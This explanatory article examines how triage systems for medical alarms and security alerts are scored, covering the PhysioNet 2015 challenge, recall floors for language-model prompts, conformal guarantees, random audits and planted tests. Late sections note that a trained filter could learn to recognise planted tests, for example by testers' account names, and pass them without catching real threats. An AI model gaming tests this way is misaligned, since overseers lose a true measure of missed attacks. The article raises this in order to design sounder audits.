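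The competition drew 38 teams. According to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, every method they submitted estimated signal quality in some way, since a loose electrode or a restless patient can produce a signal that looks like a dangerous rhythm. One event ran in real time, and the other let programs also use data from the 30 seconds after the alarm. *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports the results, with scores multiplied by 100.

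| Team and event | True alarms suppressed | False alarms suppressed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plešinger, real time (winner) | 8% | 88% | 81.39 |
| Fallet, 30 seconds more (winner) | 1% | 80% | 85.04 |
| Plešinger, 30 seconds more | 5% | 88% | 84.96 |

The real-time winner suppressed about 302 of the 343 false alarms in the hidden set. It also suppressed about 13 of the 157 true alarms, which is hard to reconcile with "minimal or no effect". Three other official entries among the top nine suppressed fewer true alarms, but they kept more false ones and scored lower.

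With the extra 30 seconds, Plešinger's program suppressed about five times as large a share of true alarms as Fallet's, but their scores differed by only 0.08 points. A hospital would probably not consider the two programs equal. Clifford and colleagues thought Fallet's result might be acceptable in clinical use, though they called this debatable. Hospitals would also have to accept alarms that sound half a minute late.

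### When suppressing an alarm still pays

The competition's score implies a closing threshold. Suppose a program has a score of $S$ over many alarms and now has to decide about one more, which is real with probability $p$. Keeping it adds, on average, $p$ to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. Suppressing it adds $1-p$ to the top and $1+4p$ to the bottom. The change in the score is roughly proportional to the addition to the top minus $S$ times the addition to the bottom, so suppressing the alarm scores better when

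$$(1-p) - S(1+4p) > p - S, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{1}{2+4S}.$$

At a score of 0.8, the threshold is $1/5.2$, or about 0.19. The threshold is higher for weaker programs. It is about 0.28 at a score of 0.4, which is close to the scores of the organisers' example programs.

Two of the five alarm types had base rates below 0.19 in the hidden set. Only 6 of the 40 alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, were true, as were 12 of the 102 for asystole, in which the heart stops beating. On the ventricular fibrillation alarms alone, a program that kept all 40 would score 15 out of 100, and one that suppressed all 40 would score 53. A program that recognises true alarms well can score higher than either, but one that can't tell true alarms from false ones does better by suppressing them all than by keeping them all.

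A larger penalty lowers the threshold. If the penalty is $k$ instead of 5, the threshold becomes $1/(2+(k-1)S)$. At a score of $S = 0.8$, $k$ would have to be about 1,250 to bring the threshold down to the 0.001 that suited the owner in the odd-hours login example.

Clifford and colleagues give no estimate of harm to support their figure of five. Some of the gap between 5 and 1,250 is reasonable, because a false alarm in intensive care does more than take up a nurse's time. The organisers cite research linking alarm noise to lost sleep and stress in patients, and those harms belong in $c$. But they seem unlikely to justify a threshold of 0.19 when a patient's heart may have stopped.

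The competition otherwise offered unusually good conditions for a score that penalises missed alarms. At least two experts reviewed every alarm, so every miss was discovered. The organisers also excluded any alarm on which the experts couldn't reach a two-thirds majority. This made the labels more reliable, but it removed the ambiguous alarms that a system rewarded for reducing noise is most likely to suppress.

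### Higher scores under the same penalty

Researchers still use the competition's public recordings to test new models, as in *SL-S4Wave* (2026). Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, reports that the highest published score on the competition's measure is 83.08, less than two points above the 2015 real-time winner's score. He also describes the neural network in *Single-modal and multi-modal false arrhythmia alarm reduction*, which kept 94% of true alarms and suppressed 92% of false ones.

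Ramachandran's model suppressed 65 of 158 true alarms, or 41%, even though his training gave true alarms about 2.2 times the weight of false ones. He chose the weights to make up for true alarms being rarer, and added nothing for the extra harm of a miss. With weights like these, an alarm is closed when its estimated probability of being true is below the base rate, which was 0.32 in his data. By the competition's formula, his model would have scored about 50. His results are weak evidence for anything more general, because he used only 498 of the 750 recordings and his counts of alarm types don't match the organisers' counts.

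The best recent results come from a larger set of 5,037 alarms, all for ventricular tachycardia, the type the 2015 teams found hardest. In *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026) trained a model to judge alarms and to reproduce the patient's blood pressure through a simple simulation of blood flow. Like Aboukhalil and colleagues' filter, it uses blood pressure to help identify alarms caused by loose electrodes. The model suppressed roughly 86% of false alarms and 4.2% of true ones, for a score of 85.08. The best earlier real-time model scored 80.08 and suppressed 8% of true alarms.

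Better detection therefore reduced both kinds of error. However, the penalty still allows a version that loses more true alarms to score higher. When Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues tested an intermediate version, in which the model reproduced the patient's signals without the simulation, the average score rose from 80.84 to 81.41, while the share of true alarms it kept fell from 93.1% to 91.7%. Both changes are small compared with the variation between training runs, but a developer choosing by score would have adopted this version.

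### Full recall on past alerts

A penalty also has to reach the model during training, and Canale's fivefold penalty mostly did not. With a recall floor, the developer can check finished versions and reject the ones that miss too much. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes such a system, built at the Chinese technology company Baidu, that selects for the highest accuracy (the share of alerts judged correctly) among versions whose recall on a set of past alerts is exactly 1.0.

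REFINE rewrites the instructions that a language model follows when it judges an alert, without retraining the model. A language model first drafts the instructions after reading 100 labeled past alerts. REFINE then tests them on small batches, giving priority to missed threats, and the model revises them based on its mistakes. REFINE keeps a revision only if recall on the batch doesn't fall and either recall or accuracy improves. Finally, it picks the most accurate version that caught every threat among the 100 alerts. If no version did, it sends every alert to a person.

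Chen and colleagues tested it on four types of alert from a large company's security centre, using 150 later alerts of each type. They compared it with the same language model without tuned instructions, and with GEPA and ACE, which revise instructions to raise accuracy but have no recall floor. The table gives recall on the later alerts, averaged over three runs.

| Type of alert | Threats | Untuned | GEPA | ACE | REFINE |
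|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 0.977 | 0.847 | 0.843 | 1.000 |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.580 | 0.807 |
| Password theft | 19 | 0.827 | 0.490 | 0.917 | 1.000 |
| Remote control by an attacker | 5 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

REFINE kept full recall on three of the four types. On the fourth, suspicious programs, it missed about 12 of the 60 threats, while GEPA missed about 31 and ACE about 25.

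Compared with the untuned model, GEPA's tuning lowered recall on all four types, and ACE's lowered it on two and raised it on one. Neither method rewards closing alerts as such, but accuracy counts a missed threat and a false alarm as equal errors, so closing an alert scores better whenever $p$ is below 0.5. The model and the alerts stayed the same and only the tuning changed, so this is some of the more direct evidence that an objective can cause missed alarms.

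REFINE's recall comes with extra false alarms. On the password-theft alerts, its accuracy fell from 0.907 on past alerts to 0.537 on later ones, with no missed threats in either set, so the share of harmless alerts it closed fell from about 90% to 47%. Most of the later harmless alerts came from programs that hadn't appeared in the past set, such as newly installed security tools, and REFINE's instructions often led the model to escalate them. Canale's trained models, in contrast, closed many unfamiliar attacks.

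Compared with ACE, REFINE caught about 10 more phishing threats and raised 23 more false alarms. For password theft, it caught between one and two more threats and raised about 44 more false alarms. Either result would be worthwhile for an owner who considers a missed threat a thousand times worse than a review. In live use, REFINE would probably raise more false alarms for each extra threat it caught, because Chen and colleagues deliberately included as many real threats as they could find, and ordinary traffic contains more harmless alerts for each threat.

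### How much the floor contributed

Besides setting a recall floor, REFINE differs from its rivals by drafting its first instructions from all 100 alerts, giving priority to missed threats and revising each batch several times. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial draft and kept the floor, none of three runs produced instructions that met the floor. When they removed the floor's checks and the repeated revisions together, one run in three still met it. They ran these tests only on past alerts about suspicious programs, and they didn't remove the floor by itself.

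They also tried applying the floor to ACE's finished instructions. For phishing, no version qualified. For suspicious programs, some did, but their recall on later alerts was 0.575, practically the same as without the floor. Perfect recall on past alerts can evidently mean that the instructions fit those alerts too closely.

A floor on recall and a penalty for misses are also more alike than Chen and colleagues suggest. They argue that no penalty could replace the floor, because one edit to the instructions can drop recall from 1.0 to 0.75 with nothing in between. That may matter during the search, but a penalty would have worked for choosing among the finished versions in their own example run. The most accurate version missed one threat and raised 5 false alarms, while the version REFINE picked missed none and raised 9. Any score that counted a miss as more than four false alarms would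 have led to the same choice, so even the PhysioNet penalty would have been enough.

The sample is too small to show that REFINE rarely misses threats. The past set for password theft contained only 8 threats, and a system that misses 31% of threats would still catch all 8 about one time in twenty ($0.69^8 \approx 0.05$), so a perfect result can't rule out a miss rate that high. The true uncertainty is larger, because REFINE selected its instructions for catching those same 8. The later alerts are a fairer test, but by the same calculation, a system that catches all 19 later threats could still have a miss rate of about 15%, and one that catches all 5 remote-control threats could have a miss rate of about 45%.

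The labels have the weakness described earlier for AACT, since they are analysts' own decisions to escalate or dismiss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect one company's standards and that full recall on past alerts doesn't guarantee full recall on future ones. They propose checking samples of closed alerts after deployment.

### Limits on the miss rate with a statistical guarantee

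Statisticians can choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate on future alerts within a stated limit. Neyman–Pearson classification sets a maximum $\alpha$ for the more serious error and then minimises the other. For triage, this means escalating as few false alarms as possible while closing at most a share $\alpha$ of real alerts. If the model's probabilities are right, the best rule is again a threshold on $p$. The limit on misses determines that threshold, so nobody has to estimate $M$.

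The organisation has to find that threshold from real alerts it already knows about. Suppose it has $n$ of them and sets the threshold just below the lowest score the model gave any of them. If future real alerts are like the known ones, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds $\alpha$ is $(1-\alpha)^n$. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%, the organisation needs at least 299 known real alerts.

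Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise and needs fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, showed how to limit the average loss on the next case. Let $\lambda$ be a setting for caution, where a higher value means that triage escalates more. For each known real alert, the loss is 1 if triage would close it at that setting and 0 if not. $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss over the $n$ known alerts, and $B$ is the largest possible loss, here 1. The method uses the least cautious setting that satisfies the limit:

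$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

The term $B/(n+1)$ has the effect of counting the next real alert as missed. Even if triage would have missed none of the known real alerts, $1/(n+1)$ must be no more than $\alpha$. For a limit of 1%, the organisation therefore needs at least 99 known real alerts, or 199 to allow one miss among them. With fewer than 99, no setting satisfies the condition, and the method falls back on the most cautious one, which escalates everything.

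The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of known cases the organisation might have collected. With exactly 99 cases, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 1%. In one example, Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed to miss at most 10% of the area of growths in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many single splits must have exceeded 10%.

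The method needs two further assumptions. One is exchangeability, which means that future real alerts could be shuffled among the known ones without anyone being able to tell. A new kind of attack violates this, and so does a set of known cases drawn only from escalated alerts, because of the selective-labels problem described earlier.

The other assumption is that more caution never increases the loss. It holds if the loss counts only alerts that triage closes. It may fail if the loss also includes attacks that tired analysts overlook, since escalating more alerts could then increase the loss. It also fails for REFINE's instructions, because a rewritten version may catch some new threats but miss some that the old version caught. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this assumption, the loss can exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*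 (2026) extends the guarantees to such cases. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that the original method still works approximately, as long as there are many more known cases than settings to choose from.

The choice of denominator matters too. If only one alert in 10,000 is real and a team limits missed attacks to 1% of all alerts instead of 1% of real ones, the system can close every alert and still meet the limit.

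### How an average can hide a whole type of attack

An overall floor can hide the loss of a rare type of attack, just as AACT's average miss rate could. Suppose an organisation has 500 real alerts of all kinds, 5 of them among the 500 odd-hours logins. A 99% recall floor allows it to miss 5 real alerts. If it closes all the logins, it misses only those 5 and removes 495 false alarms. A system that minimises false alarms while meeting the floor will favour closing groups like this, because that removes the most false alarms for each permitted miss.

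Separate floors for each type would prevent that, but each type would need its own 99 known cases. If analysts recognise 4 real odd-hours logins a month, collecting 99 takes just over two years, and triage has to escalate every such login in the meantime. Only 12 of the PhysioNet competition's 1,250 alarms were true alarms for ventricular fibrillation. With 12 cases, the lowest limit that conformal risk control can guarantee is $1/13$, or about 8%.

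An organisation could instead group similar types to reach 99 cases. This recreates the original problem on a smaller scale, because the group can meet its limit even if the system misses the rarest type in it.

### Ranking alerts by expected harm

Another approach fixes the total review time and uses it where it prevents the most harm. The system ranks alerts by $pM/c$, where $p$ is the probability that the alert is real, $M$ is the loss from missing it, and $c$ is the time needed to review it. Analysts start with the highest values and stop when their time runs out. The system can't improve its score by closing more alerts, because the total review time stays the same.

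Suppose analysts have ten hours, enough for 60 ten-minute reviews. The queue contains the 500 odd-hours logins and 100 alerts about scans of test machines. Half of the scans are real attacks, but missing one loses only 100 minutes.

| Order of review | Real attacks found, on average | Recall | Loss prevented, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability first | 30 | 0.55 | 3,000 |
| Highest expected harm first | 0.6 | 0.01 | 6,000 |

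Ranking alerts by expected harm prevents twice as much loss, even though its recall is close to zero. Recall counts every attack equally, so a floor under total recall would push analysts towards the scans.

This result depends on the guess that a missed login attack causes a loss of 10,000 minutes. If the true figure is below 5,000, the analysts should have read the scans. Overestimating every loss by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, but errors that differ between types can. Such errors are likely for rare attacks, whose damage the organisation may never have seen. People may also inflate the estimates for their own systems to move their alerts up the queue.

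A ranking also doesn't show whether there is enough review time unless someone looks at what was left unread. In the example, 440 logins remain unread, each with an expected loss of 100 minutes and a review time of ten, which is a strong case for more analysts. U.S. Bank's tests below its alert limits repeatedly supported the same conclusion.

### The same 500 logins under each objective

The four approaches can treat the odd-hours logins differently. For the recall floor, suppose the past set contains 100 such logins.

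| Objective | What it assumes | Result for the 500 logins | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold penalty, score of 0.8 | The penalty matches the harm, and misses come to light | Closes them all, since 0.01 is below 0.19 | Dangerous alerts with a low base rate |
| Recall of 1.0 on past alerts | The past set includes real cases with correct labels | Can close them all if the past set has no real case (a 37% chance) | New or rare attacks |
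| Guaranteed miss rate of 1% | At least 99 known real cases that resemble future ones | Can close them all under one limit for every type; escalates them all under a separate limit | Small types, changing attacks |
| Ranking by expected harm | Good relative estimates of probability and loss | Escalates as many as time allows | Wrong guesses about loss, too little time |

All four depend on knowing about real attacks among the alerts that triage would close, so one-sided feedback weakens each one. Randomly reviewing closed alerts can find the missing cases, though slowly for the rarest types.

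A recall floor can also conflict with a fixed amount of review time. Escalating all 500 logins takes 83 hours of review. If the team has only ten hours, no threshold can satisfy both limits, so the organisation has to hire more analysts, find a better detector or accept lower recall for that type.

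## Random review and planted tests as part of the reward

Whichever objective an organisation chooses, somebody has to find out which closed alerts were real. In random review, the organisation selects each closed alert with a probability $q$ that it sets itself, and people fully investigate the selected alerts. The discovery rate is therefore known, so the organisation can count each result as $1/q$ results when it scores or retrains the model.

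### What reviewing 5% costs and finds

Suppose triage closes all 500 odd-hours logins every month and reviewers investigate a random 5% of them. They would review 25 alerts a month, which takes 250 minutes at ten minutes each. Since 5 of the 500 are real, reviewers would see a real one about once every four months on average.

Each real case they find stands for 20, so the score charges $10{,}000/0.05 = 200{,}000$ minutes for it.

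| Cost in minutes | Escalate all 500 | Close all, review finds none | Close all, review finds one | Close all, average month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on alerts | 5,000 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Penalty for misses found | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Total in the score | 5,000 | 250 | 200,250 | 50,250 |

The average penalty now equals the owner's loss. Leaving displeasure aside, the scored threshold therefore returns to about $c/M$, the threshold the owner wanted.

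Reviewers find nothing in about 77% of months, and in those months the penalty for closing everything still looks twenty times smaller than the penalty for escalating. A team that adjusts its filter after every monthly report would usually adjust it the wrong way. Over a year, the chance of finding nothing falls to about 5%.

The team uses the same weights in retraining. It leaves unreviewed alerts out of the training data instead of labeling them benign, and counts each reviewed alert 20 times. In the earlier retraining example, this would keep the model's estimate at 0.008 on average, rather than letting it fall to 0.0008.

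Engineers can give an alert more weight by training on it more often, such as 20 times as often. Multiplying all of its rewards by 20 would have no effect, because GRPO, the training method that Canale used, cancels the overall size of the rewards for each alert.

Here the reviews are worth the time even before anyone retrains the model. Each takes ten minutes and has a 1% chance of uncovering an attack, so a review is worth 100 minutes on average if attacks are found in time to prevent the loss. Review is very slow to find rarer attacks. If one login in 5,000 were a real attack, 25 reviews a month would find one about every 17 years.

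### Pooling similar types and choosing doubtful alerts

Pooling lets the model use a finding about one type of alert to update its estimates for similar types. Suppose triage closes four similar types of login alert, each with 500 alerts and 5 attacks a month. If reviewers spread 25 reviews a month across all 2,000 alerts, they find an attack about every four months, and the model can raise its estimate for all four types. If the model treats each type separately, it gets a finding for any one type only about every 16 months.

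This works only if the types are alike. If a team pools 20 types of 500 alerts each and only the odd-hours logins contain attacks, the pooled rate is 5 in 10,000, or 0.0005. That is below the owner's threshold, so a model relying on the pooled rate would close every login even if every review were correct.

Insurers face a similar problem because they usually investigate the claims that a model rates most likely to be fraudulent. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, found in simulations that a model trained only on those claims could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud. The model did learn it when they drew claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud. They assumed that one formula links a claim's characteristics to its probability of fraud, so investigating suspicious claims also helps the model assess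 ordinary ones. They proved that, under this assumption, the model can learn from the selected claims without reweighting. An unfamiliar attack may not fit the formula, and then reweighting matters. Sampling in proportion to the prediction also makes an alert rated 0.0008 only a tenth as likely to be reviewed as one rated 0.008, which is a problem if the lower rating is wrong.

A team can also review a larger share of the alerts the model marks as doubtful. Suppose it marks 100 of the 500 logins as doubtful, and 4 of the 5 real cases are among them. Reviewing 20 of the doubtful logins and 5 of the other 400 takes the same 250 minutes, but finds an average of 0.81 real cases a month instead of 0.25. Ndichu and colleagues list a 2022 study in which choosing which alerts analysts label made each label about three times as useful, though only in simulation.

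The gain depends on the model giving low confidence scores to the alerts that are attacks. If all 5 attacks were among the other 400 alerts, reviewers would find one only every 16 months. This is a danger with new attacks, since the web-request detector described earlier rated many unfamiliar ones as harmless with high confidence. The review rate for alerts rated "safe" should therefore never fall to zero.

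Alerts the model is unsure about are also harder to label. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023), a study of suspicious emails, warns that analysts may find such cases frustrating because the analysts are often unsure about them too. In the study, each analyst's daily batch contained 14 high-risk emails, 3 uncertain ones and 3 chosen at random.

### Random audits at Pinterest

Pinterest audits a triage system in this way, though the system looks for low-quality content rather than attacks. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores items simpler filters couldn't settle. It passes the low-scoring ones automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. Pinterest audits some of the passed items and records how likely each one was to be chosen, so it can weight the results. The new model automatically passed 42% of the items it scored, compared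 with 20% for its predecessor, and its estimated miss rate was slightly lower, at about 13%.

Gao and colleagues then used six months of records to compare ways of retraining. Each month they trained a new version on 50,000 labelled items and tested it on the following month's items, assuming it passed the lower-scoring half of all items.

| Monthly retraining | Share of low-quality items missed |
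|---|---|
| None | 21.7% |
| Representative random sample | 17.7% |
| Mixture of representative, uncertain and recent items | 13.3% |

The mixture had to stay close to normal traffic in its share of low-quality items and its spread of scores. That restriction seems important because, in a separate test on the final month, retraining on the model's own errors raised the miss rate to 72%, compared with 16% for retraining on a random sample. A team that trains only on the misses its reviewers find could damage its filter in the same way.

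These figures support choosing training examples carefully, but they don't show how much the audits helped, because every retrained version could use audited items. Gao and colleagues also cap very large weights. This keeps a single finding from changing the estimate too much, but it undercounts misses among the alerts that reviewers see least often.

### Threat images at airport checkpoints

An organisation that can't wait for real cases can plant artificial ones. Many airports do this with threat image projection. An X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the security officer reports the item, and immediately shows the officer whether it was a test. At many airports under EU rules, officers who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass an exam before they return to screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger,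 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

Officers who score higher on planted images also tend to be better at finding real objects. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at one airport over four years. They compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

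Officers found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than for planted images. The planted images are useful for comparing officers, but they overstate how many real threats an officer would catch. Scoring officers reliably also takes many images. Reaching the usual minimum standard of reliability took about 93 images per officer in the first half-year and 189 in the last, because most officers were by then scoring close to the maximum.

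### Whether more frequent targets reduce misses

Planted tests are also meant to counter the tendency to miss rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 luggage images, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of them containing targets, and gave feedback during the bursts. People then missed no larger a share of targets outside the bursts than during them, but they also raised more false alarms. Later studies of airport officers and of specialists who examine cervical cells found that bursts also improved their ability to tell targets from harmless items.

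Chen and Howe tested steady planting instead of bursts. Their volunteers looked for faint letters or blurred discs, as a stand-in for tumours. Planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They compared this with the usual practice of having two people read every image. In the disc experiment, planting increased both correct detections and false alarms, but didn't convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with a disc from those without. In the letter experiment, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear with planting, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

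Professionals respond similarly. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports a laboratory test of 71 airport officers. They found more threats and raised more false alarms when half the bags contained a threat than when one in eight did. Rewards can help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, but how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward.

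More frequent targets thus reduce misses, mostly by making people more willing to report something. That may suit an owner who considers a miss a thousand times worse than a false alarm, even though it is a disappointing result for a study of perception. If planted tests led reviewers to recognise one more real login in every ten, the owner would gain an average of 1,000 minutes for each real login reviewed, enough to offset 100 needless ten-minute investigations.

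People who review closed alerts need this help more than most, since 99 of every 100 odd-hours logins they open are harmless. Planted cases in the review sample would keep them more ready to report an attack and let the organisation measure how many they miss. If they recognised only 70% of the planted cases, the organisation could divide the number of real cases they found by 0.7 to estimate the total. That estimate would be too low if the planted cases were easier to spot than the real ones, as the airport results suggest they might be.

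### Simulated attacks as tests of triage

Security teams can test triage alone by placing an artificial alert in the queue. They can also simulate an attack on the network, as the UK's cyber agency recommends for measuring detection, to test whether the detector raises an alert as well as how triage handles it. They need to record whether each missed attack was lost at detection or at triage, because a better rule for closing alerts can't recover an attack that never set one off.

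Replaying recorded attacks through a copy of the system adds nothing to analysts' queues. *CT0* (2026) describes a replay of 1.6 million labelled alerts, sorted into 47,064 groups, in which each triage method could keep about a quarter of the groups for review. One trained model kept only 6.0% of the groups that contained attacks. Ranking groups by their number of alerts kept 42.4%, and picking at random would have kept about 25%. A replay can thus easily expose a filter that would look successful if judged only by how much it reduced workload. The model was given little more than the type of alert and a rough count, so the result doesn't show that models with more evidence would do as badly.

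The filter must not have access to the answers. Tsegai and colleagues kept the labels in their replay outside the system their agents searched, and removed alerts caused by unrelated activity on the monitoring machine. A live exercise needs similar care, or the filter may learn to recognise tests by the testers' account names or addresses.

### When the tests become the target

Planted tests are a proxy too, and people can learn to pass them without getting better at finding threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport officers to rate 600 planted images, and the officers judged 34% unrealistic. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. An officer who learns to spot such flaws may score well and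 still miss a real gun.

Repetition creates the same risk. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, which could reflect greater skill or familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its image library each year, so an officer could see some images many times. Software would learn the signs of a planted test faster than an officer would. If a team retrains its filter on the planted tests, it should hold some back from training and compare the filter's results on those with the results from random review.

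Planted tests also cover only threats that somebody thought of. In another of Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, including a water bottle in 44% of images did not reduce misses of a gun that appeared in 1%. Similarly, a filter that passes every simulated ransomware attack may be no better at catching a quiet theft of data. Random review can turn up attacks that nobody imagined, provided the reviewers recognise them.

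A reward based only on planted threats also gives a perfect score to anyone who escalates everything. The airport data that Buser and colleagues used contained no usable false-alarm rate, yet some airports reward or penalise officers based on their scores. A triage score should therefore still penalise the use of analysts' time, as well as missed tests.

That penalty again creates a reason to cut the tests. Each random review adds ten minutes to the workload, as does each planted alert that triage correctly escalates, even though escalating it stops no attack. U.S. Bank ended its below-threshold tests when they kept producing unwelcome results. A manager could weaken the tests less visibly by planting easier cases or reviewing fewer alerts.

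### Who sets the closing rules

Suppose a manager whose bonus depends on workload also chooses the review rate for the 500 logins. Cutting it from 5% to 1% saves 200 minutes a month but lengthens the average wait to find a real case from four months to twenty. The manager then has a better than even chance of going a year without a discovery. Giving each discovery a larger weight would keep the average penalty correct, but a manager who expects to change jobs within the year may still prefer the lower rate.

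The obvious safeguard is to put someone whose pay and reputation don't depend on a short queue in charge of the closing rules, the review rate and the choice of tests. Aviation shows that organisations can divide the work this way. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the UK regulates threat image projection for cabin baggage, and QinetiQ, an outside contractor, creates and manages the test items. But the equipment doesn't enforce this division. Rapiscan's *Threat Image Projection*, a manufacturer's document, describes a system that lets a supervisor or manager change how often test images appear and which categories they come from.

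QinetiQ's account shows that the arrangement is practical, but not that it catches more threats. Testing whether it does would require comparing similar checkpoints, or security teams, with and without the separation.

The technical evidence is closer to a comparison, though it concerns software, not managers. Canale's limits on closing alerts, which the model couldn't change, kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that flash-lite would otherwise have closed, but they also led to more false alarms. Pinterest's retraining process can propose a new model, but can't put it into service until it passes separate checks. In both designs, the component that benefits from closing cases doesn't make the final decision about what it may close. A manager can still overrule either design, so the people who control the limits also need independence.

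Separation can lead to too many escalations, because someone who answers only for missed attacks has every reason to escalate. That person may also know less than the analysts about which alerts come from nightly backups. Analysts should still be able to propose closing rules, with a random sample of the affected alerts reviewed before a rule takes effect. The person who approves the rules should answer for all the consequences, including the use of analysts' time. Otherwise, the organisation will be rewarding people for passing alerts on instead of closing them.
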